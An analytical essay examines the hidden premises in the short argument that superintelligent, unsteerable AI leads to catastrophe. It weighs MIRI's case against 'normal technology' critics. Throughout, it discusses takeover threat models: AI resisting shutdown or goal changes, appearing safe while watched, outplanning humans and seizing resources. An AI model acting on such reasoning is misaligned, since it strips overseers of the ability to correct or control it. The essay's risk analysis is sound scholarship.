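# Hidden premises in the argument that we are building minds smarter than us that we cannot steer

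## What the one-line argument says and what it leaves out

The one-line argument for AI catastrophe is that people are building minds smarter than themselves, do not know how to steer them, and therefore face disaster. Disaster here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Researchers and campaigners use versions of the argument in speeches, interviews and essays that have no room for the longer case. Its stated premises are fairly modest. The blogger Linch notes in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (2026) that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have all said they aim to build human-level or superhuman AI. Their engineers do not write a model's behavior line by line the way they would write ordinary software. Whether disaster follows from those two facts depends on assumptions about what such a system would do, what it could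 do, and how people would respond.

### A family of short statements

The worry is almost as old as the electronic computer. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk broadcast on BBC Radio on 15 May 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing argued that a suitably programmed computer could count as a brain. Near the end, he discussed why people dislike the idea. A thinking machine, he said, "might think more intelligently than we do, and then where should we be?" He left the question more or less open. He suggested that people might keep the machines subservient by cutting the power at well-chosen moments, but said that even then the species would feel humbled. He thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

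Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, was more specific in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He knew of checkers programs that could beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of learning. His warning concerns a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to step in once it has started. Whoever uses such a machine had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it." Speed is enough for this to go wrong, even if the machine is no cleverer than its makers. Wiener also asked his readers to picture an educated Greek slave with a duller Roman master, and supposed that such slaves must often have governed their masters.

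Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, regularly uses a similar comparison as a warning. In May 2023, just after leaving Google, he said he knew of no case in which less intelligent things control more intelligent ones (Fortune, 2023). In an interview at the end of 2024, he allowed one exception, a baby controlling its mother. He called it the only good example he knew, and added that the gap in intelligence is small and that evolution had to work hard to produce that control (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, 2024). The same month, he asked on BBC Radio 4 how many examples people know of "a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent thing" (Macao News, 2024). The essay *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* describes a later podcast in which he asked the host the same question and the host answered "Zero."

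Hinton draws a guarded conclusion from this. In his *Banquet speech* (2024), he told guests at the Nobel dinner that "we have no idea whether we can stay in control," and in the Nobel Prize interview he called it crazy to say that everything will be fine and equally crazy to say that a takeover is inevitable.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, is much more confident. Aaron Scher of MIRI told the Washington State broadcaster TVW in 2026 that the field is trying to build AI far smarter than all humans and that "we don't know how to do that safely." He said the result would be catastrophic if humanity went ahead "with our current methods and our current understanding." MIRI's Nate Soares attaches much the same condition on the podcast Clearer Thinking, where he starts from the observation that AIs are "grown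 rather than crafted." Under this condition, the forecast depends on our present ignorance about steering and would no longer hold if we found a reliable method.

Linch's version has four steps. First, companies are building systems that will outperform people at nearly everything that matters in the economy and in war. Second, many of these systems will be minds that seek goals in the real world. Third, nobody can specify what goals they will have or check what they will do. Fourth, "this can all end very badly."

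These statements are plainly related, but the one-line argument has no known canonical author, and its wording changes with the speaker. A MIRI employee wrote *Deadly by Default*, an 8,000-word primer, after finding no short, self-contained document that set out the case from start to finish.

Short forms of the argument also make a dispute hard to follow. TVW set Scher's warning beside the opinion of Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, that talk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. LeCun may think that the machines will not be so clever, that they will not want to take over, or that someone will stop them, but the exchange does not show which.

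### The basic terms

*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the one-line argument, "smarter than us" usually means this or something well on the way to it, so a program that only wins at chess does not count.

*Steering* a system means getting it to pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. Most of the difficulty lies in those situations. Developers first train a network to predict text, then use many practice scenarios to train it to behave as a helpful assistant. Linch grants that this works up to a point but expects it to fail as systems meet situations unlike any of those scenarios.

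A system is *goal-directed* if it tends to bring about a certain outcome by choosing whatever actions lead to it, including new ones. A thermostat barely qualifies because it can only switch the heating on and off, while a traveler who misses the last train and looks for a bus qualifies fully. Saying that an AI "wants" something means that it behaves like the traveler, whether or not it has feelings or is conscious.

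The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. *AI risk, executive summary*, a two-page text for journalists on MIRI's case, illustrates it with a spam filter that becomes extremely intelligent. The filter may understand that its programmers did not want it to have spammers killed, but it has no motive to care, because its only goal is to reduce spam.

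*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that many different final goals, though not necessarily all, give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. For example, Hinton argues in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* that a system that can reason will see that it cannot achieve its goals if it stops existing, so it will adopt survival as a sub-goal even though nobody built that in.

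### Two stated premises and four unstated ones

Written out, the one-line argument looks like this:

1. AI will be smarter than people.
2. People cannot steer it.
3. Therefore there will be a catastrophe.

Logicians call an argument valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. To show that an argument is invalid, one describes a possible case, however unlikely, in which the premises are true and the conclusion is not. Such cases are easy to find here, because neither stated premise mentions what the AI will do. Four further assumptions supply what is missing:

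- The *agency assumption*: highly capable AI systems will pursue goals across many situations.
- The *conflict assumption*: a system that people fail to steer will act against their vital interests.
- The *power assumption*: greater intelligence becomes greater control over events in the world.
- The *adaptation assumption*: people will not notice and correct the problem before it is irreversible.

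The conclusion follows from the six premises together, provided that the power is enough to overcome everyone who would resist, including people with other AI systems. Scher's sentence contains none of the four assumptions. The other short versions contain one or two, and not always the same ones. A small story for each assumption shows what happens to the argument without it.

A hypothetical system knows more than every physicist and physician alive but does nothing except answer questions. Its developers cannot steer it. They want brief, practical answers, but it gives long ones, sometimes to a related question that nobody asked, and no retraining fixes this. Between questions it does nothing, and it does not work toward any state of the world in preference to another. (Because it pursues nothing, it does not pursue what its developers intend, so the second premise is true of it even on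 the strict definition of steering.) People may still be harmed by acting on its mistakes, or may use its answers to build weapons. Hinton counts misuse as a separate and more immediate risk, one in which people remain in charge. It is not the disaster that the one-line argument predicts, which is missing here because the system lacks agency.

Linch saw this gap and made agency an explicit premise. He writes that many readers picture future AI as a glorified encyclopedia, and he thinks armies and companies will not settle for one. A drone that plans its own attack will often beat one that waits for a slow human to approve each move, and an AI that runs the whole factory is worth more than one that advises the manager. People could in principle resist these incentives, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, proposes to do so. His "Scientist AI," as *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*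 describes it, would make predictions and give advice but take no action of its own. So the question-answering machine is a design that serious people want to build, as well as a thought experiment for testing an inference.

Suppose now that the system has goals, but harmless ones. A company tries to train a superhuman drug designer, but training produces a system whose only goal is to complete a particular finite catalogue of knots. It plans ahead, improvises when it gets stuck, and ignores every instruction to do anything else. It needs no more computers than it already has, and it stops when the catalogue is complete. The company loses its investment, but nobody else is harmed, even though the system is an agent and could be arbitrarily powerful.

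Instrumental convergence is the usual reason for thinking that such a case would be rare. An agent with an open-ended goal can always use more computers and be a little safer from interruption. The knot catalogue is an exception because the story makes the goal finite and the available means adequate. Linch's examples show how easily a goal can fall outside this exception. If an AI's goals include running data centers as efficiently as possible, it may do better on a much colder planet, or on one without an atmosphere, and people would then die as a side effect, even if the AI didn't hate them. The two stated premises don't establish whether the goals that training actually produces are more like the catalogue or more like the data centers, which is a question of fact.

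The power assumption fails if a highly intelligent system has no means to act. Such a system might want the land and electricity that people depend on, and have a detailed plan to get them. But it runs in one building with no outside connection, its operators have learned to disregard its suggestions, and every step of its plan requires factories, money and allies that it cannot obtain by thinking. Nobody can steer this system, because nobody can change its goals, but people can still limit what it is able to do.

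Hinton's question bears most directly on this assumption, since it is about who controls whom. Readers of *AI risk, executive summary* argued over a similar claim. One suggested opening the text by saying that history has shown it to be hopeless to control someone significantly smarter than oneself. Another replied that the Soviet political elite, by most accounts not geniuses, had little trouble controlling world-class physicists. This is a fair counterexample to the claim, and better documented than Wiener's Greek slave. It is doubtful how far it applies to AI, because physicists and party officials differ in intelligence by much less than people and a superintelligence would. But Hinton's evidence is limited in a similar way, because the smarter things that come to a listener's mind are people and animals, which already have goals, needs and bodies. We cannot tell from such cases how much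 of the control these people and animals have over others comes from intelligence and how much from the other traits.

Finally, suppose the system is an agent with the power to act on its goals, and those goals clash with human needs. It manages freight for half a continent, and in its second week it begins to divert fuel from hospitals to its own generators. Dispatchers notice, operators cut it off, engineers repair what they can, and governments ban the training method that produced it. Some patients have died, but humanity keeps control of its future and knows more than it did before.

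Turing's idea of turning off the power at strategic moments is a remedy of this kind, and nine years later Wiener gave a reason to distrust it. People can only intervene if they learn in time that they should. He imagined the owner of an automated bottle factory who goes bankrupt on unsold stock because he learns six months late that he should have stopped production. He also retold the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who would have drowned if he had had to search his master's library for the spell that stops the broom. Wiener wrote that an "intelligent understanding" of what a machine is doing may arrive long after the machine has finished. He stated the adaptation assumption outright, while most later short versions of the argument leave it unstated.

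### How the assumptions depend on one another

Someone who rejects the agency assumption has usually rejected other assumptions too. Ordinary conflict requires agency. A machine without goals can do damage, as a failing dam can, but it does not compete for resources or look for a way around the people who try to stop it. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence, the two theses that most often support the conflict assumption, are claims about agents, so they do not apply to a system that only answers questions. Power is a partial exception, because such a system could make its owners very powerful. But the one-line argument requires control to pass to the AI itself, which again requires a system that pursues something.

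Conflict and power do not depend on each other in this way. The system in the basement is hostile but weak, and the knot cataloguer could be powerful without doing any harm.

Adaptation is the most mixed of the four assumptions, because part of the case for expecting it to fail rests on the other three. *AI risk, executive summary* says that a dangerous AI will have a motive to seem safe in any controlled training setting. A powerful one could then obstruct repairs. But people can also fail to adapt for reasons that have nothing to do with the AI. Hinton said in Stockholm that companies pursuing short-term profits will not make safety their top priority. That would be a problem even if the AI hid nothing.

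These links matter to anyone who wants to put a number on the argument. Write A for agency, C for conflict, W for power and N for the failure to adapt. The probability that all four hold is then

P(A) × P(C given A) × P(W given A and C) × P(N given A, C and W).

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four factors is 0.8, so their product is about 0.41. If a hostile and powerful agent would almost certainly prevent its own correction, the last factor is close to 1 and the product rises to about 0.51. A person who estimates the four chances as if they were independent and multiplies them will therefore tend to get too low a figure. A stronger conclusion also requires higher factors. Soares's claim that building superhuman AI soon by present methods would be "a death sentence" requires every factor to be near 1. Hinton made a milder claim at his Nobel news conference, which the University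 of Toronto recorded, that no one really knows whether people will be able to control such systems. His claim requires only that nobody can rule out the four assumptions.

None of the four stories shows that the conclusion is false. A test of validity requires only that they be possible, and some may be very improbable. People often leave out premises because they seem too obvious to mention. "The river is rising and there is no flood wall, so the village is in danger" omits that the village lies beside the river on low ground, but the omission doesn't make the village any safer. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which lists gaps in a longer form of the argument, Katja Grace likewise allows that a gap "is not necessarily unfillable" and that she may think a given one can probably be filled. Defenders of the one-line argument go further, claiming that a sufficiently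 capable system would fill all four gaps at once.

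## The view that the four assumptions follow from one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, made the best-known case for this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Rob Bensinger and colleagues had reached the same conclusion a month earlier in MIRI's essay *The Problem*. They report that MIRI's research leadership would put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively. It is hard to get a figure that high by multiplying four separate guesses, because even if both stated premises were certain, four equally likely assumptions would each need a probability above 0.97.

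Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues think the factors are that high because a single fact underlies them all. They call a machine "smarter than us" if it is better than people at bringing about outcomes in the world. They argue that once such a machine exists, it will pursue something and be able to get it, and people will not be able to take it back. In their view, what it pursues will be bad for people because nobody knows how to choose its aims.

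### Intelligence as prediction and steering

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket motor and a hamster wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn some other form of energy into motion, so both are engines. In the same way, they call anything intelligent that does the work of intelligence. The work has two parts: predicting the world and steering it toward some outcomes rather than others. (Here the machine does the steering. The premise that people cannot steer AI is about what developers can do to the machine.)

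Predictions have an objective yardstick. Suppose the sky has an 80% chance of being blue, and a trainer rewards an AI in proportion to the probability it gave to whatever turns out to be true. An honest forecast of 80% blue and 20% not blue earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (The supplement has 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) A forecast of 100% blue earns 0.8, so the trainer is teaching overconfidence. Rewarding the logarithm of the probability removes the problem. An AI that announces a probability *q* of blue can then expect

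0.8 ln *q* + 0.2 ln(1 − *q*),

which is highest when *q* is 0.8. There is one world to check forecasts against, so good predictors come to agree as they improve, and more data and computing power will often correct a mistake without anyone having to understand it.

There is no such standard for steering the world. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled, and an observer can't grade either one's moves without knowing which side that general is on. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from decision theory. Roughly, an agent that pursues some outcomes over others without wasting its opportunities acts as if it had probabilities for what will happen and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. The theorem does not restrict which outcomes get the high numbers. On this view, a developer can make a system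 more capable while its goals stay whatever training happened to make them.

Other MIRI writers use similar definitions. Duncan Sabien, the MIRI employee who wrote *Deadly by Default*, says intelligence consists of perceiving the world, understanding it, and turning that understanding into effective action. MIRI defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones," so a machine that would lose a war against people does not qualify.

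### From hard tasks to stubborn aims

Soares gave the argument for agency in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Language models at that time were poor at long projects, such as large feats of engineering or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. They also didn't seem to want anything, and some people took comfort in that. Soares thinks these are the same observation. In a large and surprising world, long projects keep running into setbacks, and whoever finishes one has to return to the same target after each. He says a system that does this "wants" the target in the behaviorist sense. We might start saying that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

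MIRI's example is Stockfish, the leading chess program. Stockfish plays to win whatever its opponent does, but it changes its plans as soon as a move upsets them. MIRI concludes that combining a rigid aim with flexible means is close to necessary for superintelligence. It is not sufficient, since Stockfish does this and can only play chess.

Some of this is true by definition. If wanting an outcome means reliably reaching it despite obstacles, then a system that reliably reaches distant outcomes despite obstacles wants them, and Soares says that the connection feels "almost tautological." The definition doesn't settle which useful tasks require such a system. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether an AI could cure Alzheimer's disease without persistence, planning and initiative. They answer "Possibly," because a simple drug might be enough.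 A simple drug is less likely to work for cancer, they think, and less likely still for aging. They present these as guesses about biology. The agency assumption therefore depends on how hard a problem people want solved.

A system that persists in a task also won't necessarily work against people to finish it. A later reviewer of Soares's essay on the forum LessWrong saw three ways to avoid that outcome. A system might want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, as many people do, and might choose integrity whenever the two conflict. Its drive might not extend to situations in which betraying people would be to its advantage. Or people could decline to build systems that pursue long projects on their own.

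### Why training would not supply the right aim

The next claim is that a system's aims need not be the ones its developers trained for. In his 2023 essay, Soares admits he gives even less argument for this claim than for the first. His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favored whatever left more descendants, but it produced creatures that want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Acting on these wants generally led to descendants until people invented birth control.

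MIRI also gives a reason why training might go the same way. Developers can measure what a system does and adjust the network until it does better, but they have no way to give it a particular aim or check that it has that aim. Sabien describes the result as a problem of selection. Developers keep the systems that pass their tests, but the tests cannot distinguish a system that pursues X for its own sake from one that aims at Y and pursues X because it is useful for now. He expects the second kind to be far more common because there are so many possible Ys.

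In the Clearer Thinking interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Spencer Greenberg objected several times that chatbots have become much more helpful and better behaved. Soares answered that this could be because developers are learning how to make AI care about the right things, or because the systems have odd drives that happen to produce helpful behavior in training. Both theories predict chatbots that mostly help, so their helpfulness does not favor either.

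Evidence that both theories predict equally well doesn't favor either one, so it is no reason for reassurance or alarm. Soares knows this, and looks for cases where the theories make different predictions. He points to chatbots that encourage a user's delusions even though they can say, when asked, that someone in that state should be told to get some sleep. He also points to chatbots inventing case law in legal briefs, which continued for years despite instructions to stop. Such cases show that training can miss its target, but not how far it would miss with a much more capable system. For that, Soares relies on the example of evolution, which he grants is a different process from the one that trains neural networks.

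Yudkowsky and Soares insist that a mind's intelligence does not determine what it aims for. No part of this step is therefore true by definition, and they have to show from the facts about training that the AI will aim for something bad.

### From strange aims to human extinction

MIRI fears strange aims, though most sound harmless, because of instrumental convergence. Bensinger and colleagues argue for it informally, without using the formal results on power-seeking. If an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall is. So is an attempt to shut the AI down or to give it a different goal, since a system with the new goal would leave the ball where it was.

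Even if people stand aside, they are in danger for other reasons. They live on sunlight, water, air and food, which are also useful for almost any other purpose. They could build a second superintelligence with different aims. And an AI building machines that build more machines could, within months, produce enough waste heat to make the planet too hot for life.

MIRI considers the hope that a superintelligence would rather trade with people than get rid of them. Economists since Ricardo have pointed out that a party who is better at everything can still gain by trading with a weaker one, but this assumes that the stronger party can't gain more by taking what the weaker one has. People, for example, did not keep trading with horses after the car arrived. Soares also doesn't take much comfort from the thought that an AI might care about people a little, since humans cared a little about wolves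 and bred them into dogs.

The knot cataloguer, whose only aim is to finish a finite list, is still logically possible. Sabien accepts that a superintelligence could be the kind of system that stops when the result is good enough. But he worries that nobody knows how to build one on purpose, or how to tell it from a relentless system that has learned to look like one. He also expects companies to make each successor a bit more relentless than the last, because it will get more done.

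### Outplanning people, once

To show that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people. In one week, such a nation would do about 190 years of thinking. Bensinger and colleagues say it would beat us for the same reason that a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one.

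They consider the objection that thinking faster doesn't make experiments run faster, just as a car that is a hundred times faster doesn't let anyone shop for groceries a hundred times faster. They answer that people already find ways to run fewer tests when tests are expensive. Google's programmers try several designs a day, while the designers of space probes plan for years and run simulations because they will get only one launch. A very fast mind could plan every project as thoroughly as a space probe, and could favor tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can be tested more quickly.

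All of these claims rest on arguments that one can dispute, but MIRI proposes the factor of ten thousand without deriving it. It notes that transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, then offers ten thousand as a floor. No one has measured how fast a machine would do original science.

The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* disagrees with much of the book but finds this step its strongest. The review compares human plans for containing a superintelligence to five-year-olds' plans for stealing cookies. The children lie to one parent about what the other said, not realizing that parents can text each other. They are amazed when a parent works out what happened from the superglue on the floor and on their hands. By this comparison, a plan can look foolproof to the weaker side because that side doesn't know what would give it away.

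Sabien relies more on definition. A system that cannot handle people at least as well as the best politician or therapist, he writes, "clearly isn't a superintelligence in the way we're using the term." This answers the objection that a brilliant machine might be hopeless at persuasion, but only by not calling such a machine a superintelligence. He also argues that if a company had a system that excelled at everything except dealing with people, the first competitor to add that skill would become enormously rich.

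The last step concerns adaptation. People usually make technology safe by letting it fail and fixing it. MIRI argues that this stops working when an AI first becomes able to take control, because every earlier test took place when it could not. You learn little about what someone would do with an army by watching how he uses power in a board game, when he knows he is being watched. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares the situation to a Mars probe that engineers could not go and repair. The probe flew for 330 days and fell silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel vapor had leaked through a valve during the flight and caused an explosion when the engine restarted.

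This step doesn't require a sudden leap in ability. Soares said in the Clearer Thinking interview that AI systems which rapidly improve themselves are "not central at all" to his case. Even if AI improves slowly, there will be a first time that a takeover attempt would succeed. But slower progress gives people more time to study systems that are nearly as dangerous. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one commenter estimated that three years of work on near-human systems would make a takeover about three times less likely. MIRI answers, partly on political grounds, that finding out a system is dangerous does not make it safe, and that a cautious company that stops will not stop its competitors. So the failure to adapt depends on how governments and companies behave and doesn't follow from anything about the machine's intelligence.

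### How much the definition settles

The sharpest objection to the chain is that its authors get their conclusion out of a word. A reviewer makes it in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps predicts a commute without driving the car. If one says that intelligence includes steering the world, then any sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world by definition, and a claim that needed evidence has become a tautology. (Steven Pinker has a broader quarrel with this concept of intelligence.)

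Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered this objection in their supplement, arguing that very good prediction requires steering. Someone who wants to predict the physical world has to design experiments, carry them out and change course when, for example, their magnets are too weak. The reviewer replies that this shows only that systems that do not act will be unable to make certain predictions, which seems right. So the argument does not rule out a machine that predicts a great deal without pursuing any goals, though it would be worse at science than one that could run its own experiments.

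The reviewer is less convincing in claiming that the parts of current AI agents that set goals and make plans are conventional, interpretable software that engineers attach to a language model. Soares told Greenberg that developers train reasoning models by letting them produce long chains of reasoning and reinforcing the chains that reach a correct solution. Planning learned this way is as much a product of training as the rest of the network.

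Whether the definition makes the power assumption true depends on whether "better at steering the world" describes a skill or results. If it describes a skill, a machine is smarter when it would achieve more of its aims than a person would from the same position with the same tools. Power does not follow from this, because the hostile system in the sealed basement may have the skill and still achieve nothing. If it describes results, a machine is smarter only when it actually achieves its aims. Power then follows trivially, but the system in the basement no longer counts as smarter than people, even if it proves many theorems. On this reading, we also can't say that companies are building something smarter than us until we know that it will have the factories, money and allies it needs.

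The second reading moves the uncertainty to another premise without reducing it. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that companies will build a machine that beats the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and a 50% chance that such a machine could overpower humanity. The chance of a machine that can do both is 45%. If this person then defines "smarter" as able to do both, the power assumption becomes certain, but the chance that people are building something smarter falls from 90% to 45%. It would be a mistake to combine this certainty, which depends on the new definition, with the original 90%, which was based on test scores and company announcements.

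Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers they can use a different definition elsewhere, since "Words are just words." Read charitably, they are claiming that companies are trying to build machines that do everything people do to change the world, and that these machines will have room to act because they would be useless without it. MIRI accepts that a superintelligence buried deep underground with no network connection would be harmless, but answers that nobody is spending this much money on something to bury. That is a reasonable forecast about companies and their customers, and it supports the power assumption with a fact about the world, which a definition can't do.

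It also shows where a reader can reject the argument. The reviewer in The Argument more or less accepts the book's title but bets that no one will succeed in building what it describes. In the reviewer's opinion, the book barely argues for a premise it needs, which is that people can't build a system superhumanly good at answering questions honestly without also giving it long-term goals.

### Soares's answer to the list of gaps

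Soares gave the most compact defense of the chain in a four-clause Twitter reply to Katja Grace's list of gaps in the longer argument for AI catastrophe.

Grace's first group of gaps concerns agency. She argues that a system can tend to bring about an outcome without taking every effective opportunity to do so. Soares answers that "narrow non-optimizers can exist but won't matter." He claims only that determined agents will decide what happens, and gives up the claim that every capable system will be one.

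Her second group concerns bad goals. Machines learn what human faces look like well enough to draw convincing ones, so perhaps they can learn human values just as well. Soares asks to be woken "when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human." He later explained that an AI may know what a face is and still produce something inhuman if asked for the most facelike image possible. A commenter objected that the most probable output of an image generator is a normal face. Others replied that an AI with a goal looks for the outcome that scores highest, which need not be a typical one. Someone else doubted that real agents choose plans by pushing their own concepts to an extreme. People looking for a partner, for example, don't search for whatever would most strongly trigger their idea of a good relationship. The dispute about values therefore depends partly on agency, and on how single-minded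 a capable system would be.

On power, Grace doubts that superior intelligence would overwhelm every other advantage, but Soares writes that "ribosomes show that cognition-bound superpowers exist." Ribosomes are the molecular machines that build proteins inside every living cell. They show that matter can be arranged into tiny factories far beyond anything human engineers can design, and Soares thinks the main obstacle to building such factories is that we don't know how. A mind that worked it out would gain an enormous power by thinking. The example shows that such powers exist, but not how much laboratory work it would take to turn the idea into a working factory.

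Finally, Grace suggests that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to corporations, which are goal-directed and more capable than any individual but have not destroyed us. Soares replies that combining people cannot produce a superintelligent corporation, and that if it could, he would want someone to give that corporation good values too.

The tweet has no separate clause on adaptation, but its first clause depends on an assumption about it. Narrow systems will be irrelevant only if they cannot help people detect or contain the first dangerous agent. If they can help, what people build before that agent arrives may matter a great deal.

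## The view that AI remains a technology within ordinary limits

Soares dismisses narrow systems because he expects the first determined agent to surpass anything people have built by then. Another group of critics disagrees. They often grant that AI will become smarter than people, and some grant that it will pursue goals. But they think its influence will grow only as fast as people give it the money, machines and authority it needs, and that people will learn from their mistakes along the way. They mainly reject the power assumption and the adaptation assumption.

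### Capability, power and the spread of inventions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, named the view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Dean Ball (2026), in *2023, Or, Why I am Not a Doomer*, takes them to mean that AI will follow the pattern of other general-purpose technologies, such as writing. These technologies transform human affairs in wild and unpredictable ways, but through a process of invention and diffusion that people can influence. "Normal" in this sense does not mean dull, though readers can easily take it that way. On Ball's reading, Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly arguing against people who compare AI to a new species or a nuclear bomb.

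They distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do when somebody gives it a task and the means to carry it out, from its power, which is how much it can change in the world. A program that reads X-rays better than any radiologist is very capable, but it has no power until a hospital lets its readings determine who gets surgery. The hospital's managers, insurers and regulators must all agree to that, and any of them can change their minds. The hostile system in the sealed basement was an extreme case of capability without power. On this view, most real systems start out in a milder version of the same position.

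Narayanan and Kapoor also separate invention, application and diffusion. Someone invents a method, other people build products with it, and then organizations adopt the products and rearrange their work around them. Progress in the laboratory does little to speed up that reorganization. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but for decades most buyers replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains in output came around the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

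Slow diffusion is a reason to expect people and institutions to keep control. A dangerous flaw in a new system will probably show up while few people depend on the system, and those in charge can wait until it has a good record in smaller jobs before giving it more authority. An AI that designs drugs would first suggest molecules to chemists, then perhaps order its own experiments, and only much later, if ever, run a factory.

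This account fits technologies that do nothing until somebody uses them. The usual pace of adoption might not hold back a goal-directed system, which could get what it needs without permission by stealing it or persuading one careless employee. A good record in small jobs is also weaker evidence if the system detects that people are checking, as in MIRI's board-game comparison. Competitors may also give a system authority before it has a record. In Linch's example of a drone that plans its own attack, an army does this because its enemy might do it first.

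The case for gradual control is therefore more convincing where the limits don't depend on the system's motives. An X-ray program with no connection to the hospital's bank account can't empty it, whatever the program is trying to do. We would need evidence about human behavior to judge how often people will keep such limits in place, and statistics to tell how quickly organizations are adopting AI.

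### Why physicists do not run the world

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, reached the distinction by way of an awkward conversation. Someone asked him what intelligence is, and he answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. In that case, the other person asked, isn't Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin? Patel conceded that he had basically defined intelligence as power. (MIRI's definition has the same problem if "better at steering the world" describes results.)

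Patel considers a narrower definition of intelligence, something like skill with abstract concepts. The most powerful people do not have the most of this skill. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get lots of people to work with you. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, which gives him a lot of authority. An AI trained to be very good at coding does not gain that kind of authority by getting better at coding.

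Some of his readers were not persuaded. One asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Comparing presidents with physicists covers only people who are already fairly clever. Charisma and appetite for risk may well decide who gets power among them, but that doesn't show that intelligence would matter little if the gap were far wider. Another reader pointed out that an AI can copy itself and share what it has learned with the copies, so it may not need to recruit strangers as a politician does.

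Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with income, while national IQ correlates strongly with how nations fare. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, which helped it build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world.

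Patel gives reasons to doubt that one brilliant machine could take over by scheming, but in his alternative, firms run by people still lose to automated ones. If nobody could steer the automated firms, people might lose control of the economy over decades without any AI breaking a law. That would take longer than the outcome MIRI describes, so the argument would depend more on the adaptation assumption.

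### Ball's complaint about superintelligence

Ball, a policy writer formerly at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, accepts that AI is improving quickly. In an earlier job, he and his colleagues tried GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on basic classification tasks for policy research, and it failed. By 2023, language models could do the same tasks easily. He expects AI to match, and probably exceed, the importance of most earlier general-purpose technologies.

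He disagrees with "the doomers" that some future model will transform the world simply by existing, so quickly that people have no say in what happens. He thinks they believe this because they assume superintelligence can "do anything." He admits that most of them are too smart to put it like that, so he instead accuses them of extreme hand-waving. When asked how a superintelligence would manage some feat, he says, they answer that of course it could, because it is a superintelligence.

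Sabien's remark that a system hopeless with people "clearly isn't a superintelligence" comes close to this pattern. But MIRI also argues for particular abilities, for example when it explains how a fast mind could get by with fewer experiments. Ball's complaint is useful as a demand for more such arguments. Anyone who says a machine could build its own factories should be able to say roughly where the steel would come from, how long the work would take and who might notice.

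The complaint does not defeat the power assumption, however, because an AI could overcome humanity without being able to do everything. It might be unable to predict next year's weather or build a working factory in a week and still win. A critic who shows that superintelligence has limits also has to show that those limits would prevent a takeover.

One of Ball's own examples also weakens his case. He argues that technology has been overwhelmingly good for people, and his first example is language, which he says nobody designed and which grew more sophisticated over countless years until it crossed a threshold. He adds that the limited evidence suggests the people who had language "quickly conquered" all the people who did not. If so, a cognitive advantage has given its holders control over events at least once, and the losing side's institutions did not slow them enough to prevent it. Ball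 could answer that people did the conquering and language was only their tool. That answer applies to AI only as long as AI remains a tool, so he would have to deny the agency assumption as well. This is harder to deny because he also writes that it is as though our knowledge were gaining the ability to act.

### The quarrel between Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, dismissed scenarios of AI doom in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). On 20 September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, tired of reading that people like him were paranoid, challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He called such debates a spectator sport, apologized for any offense, and repeated that most doom scenarios are preposterous. Alexander soon published a reply, and Pinker returned to the subject at length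 that November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

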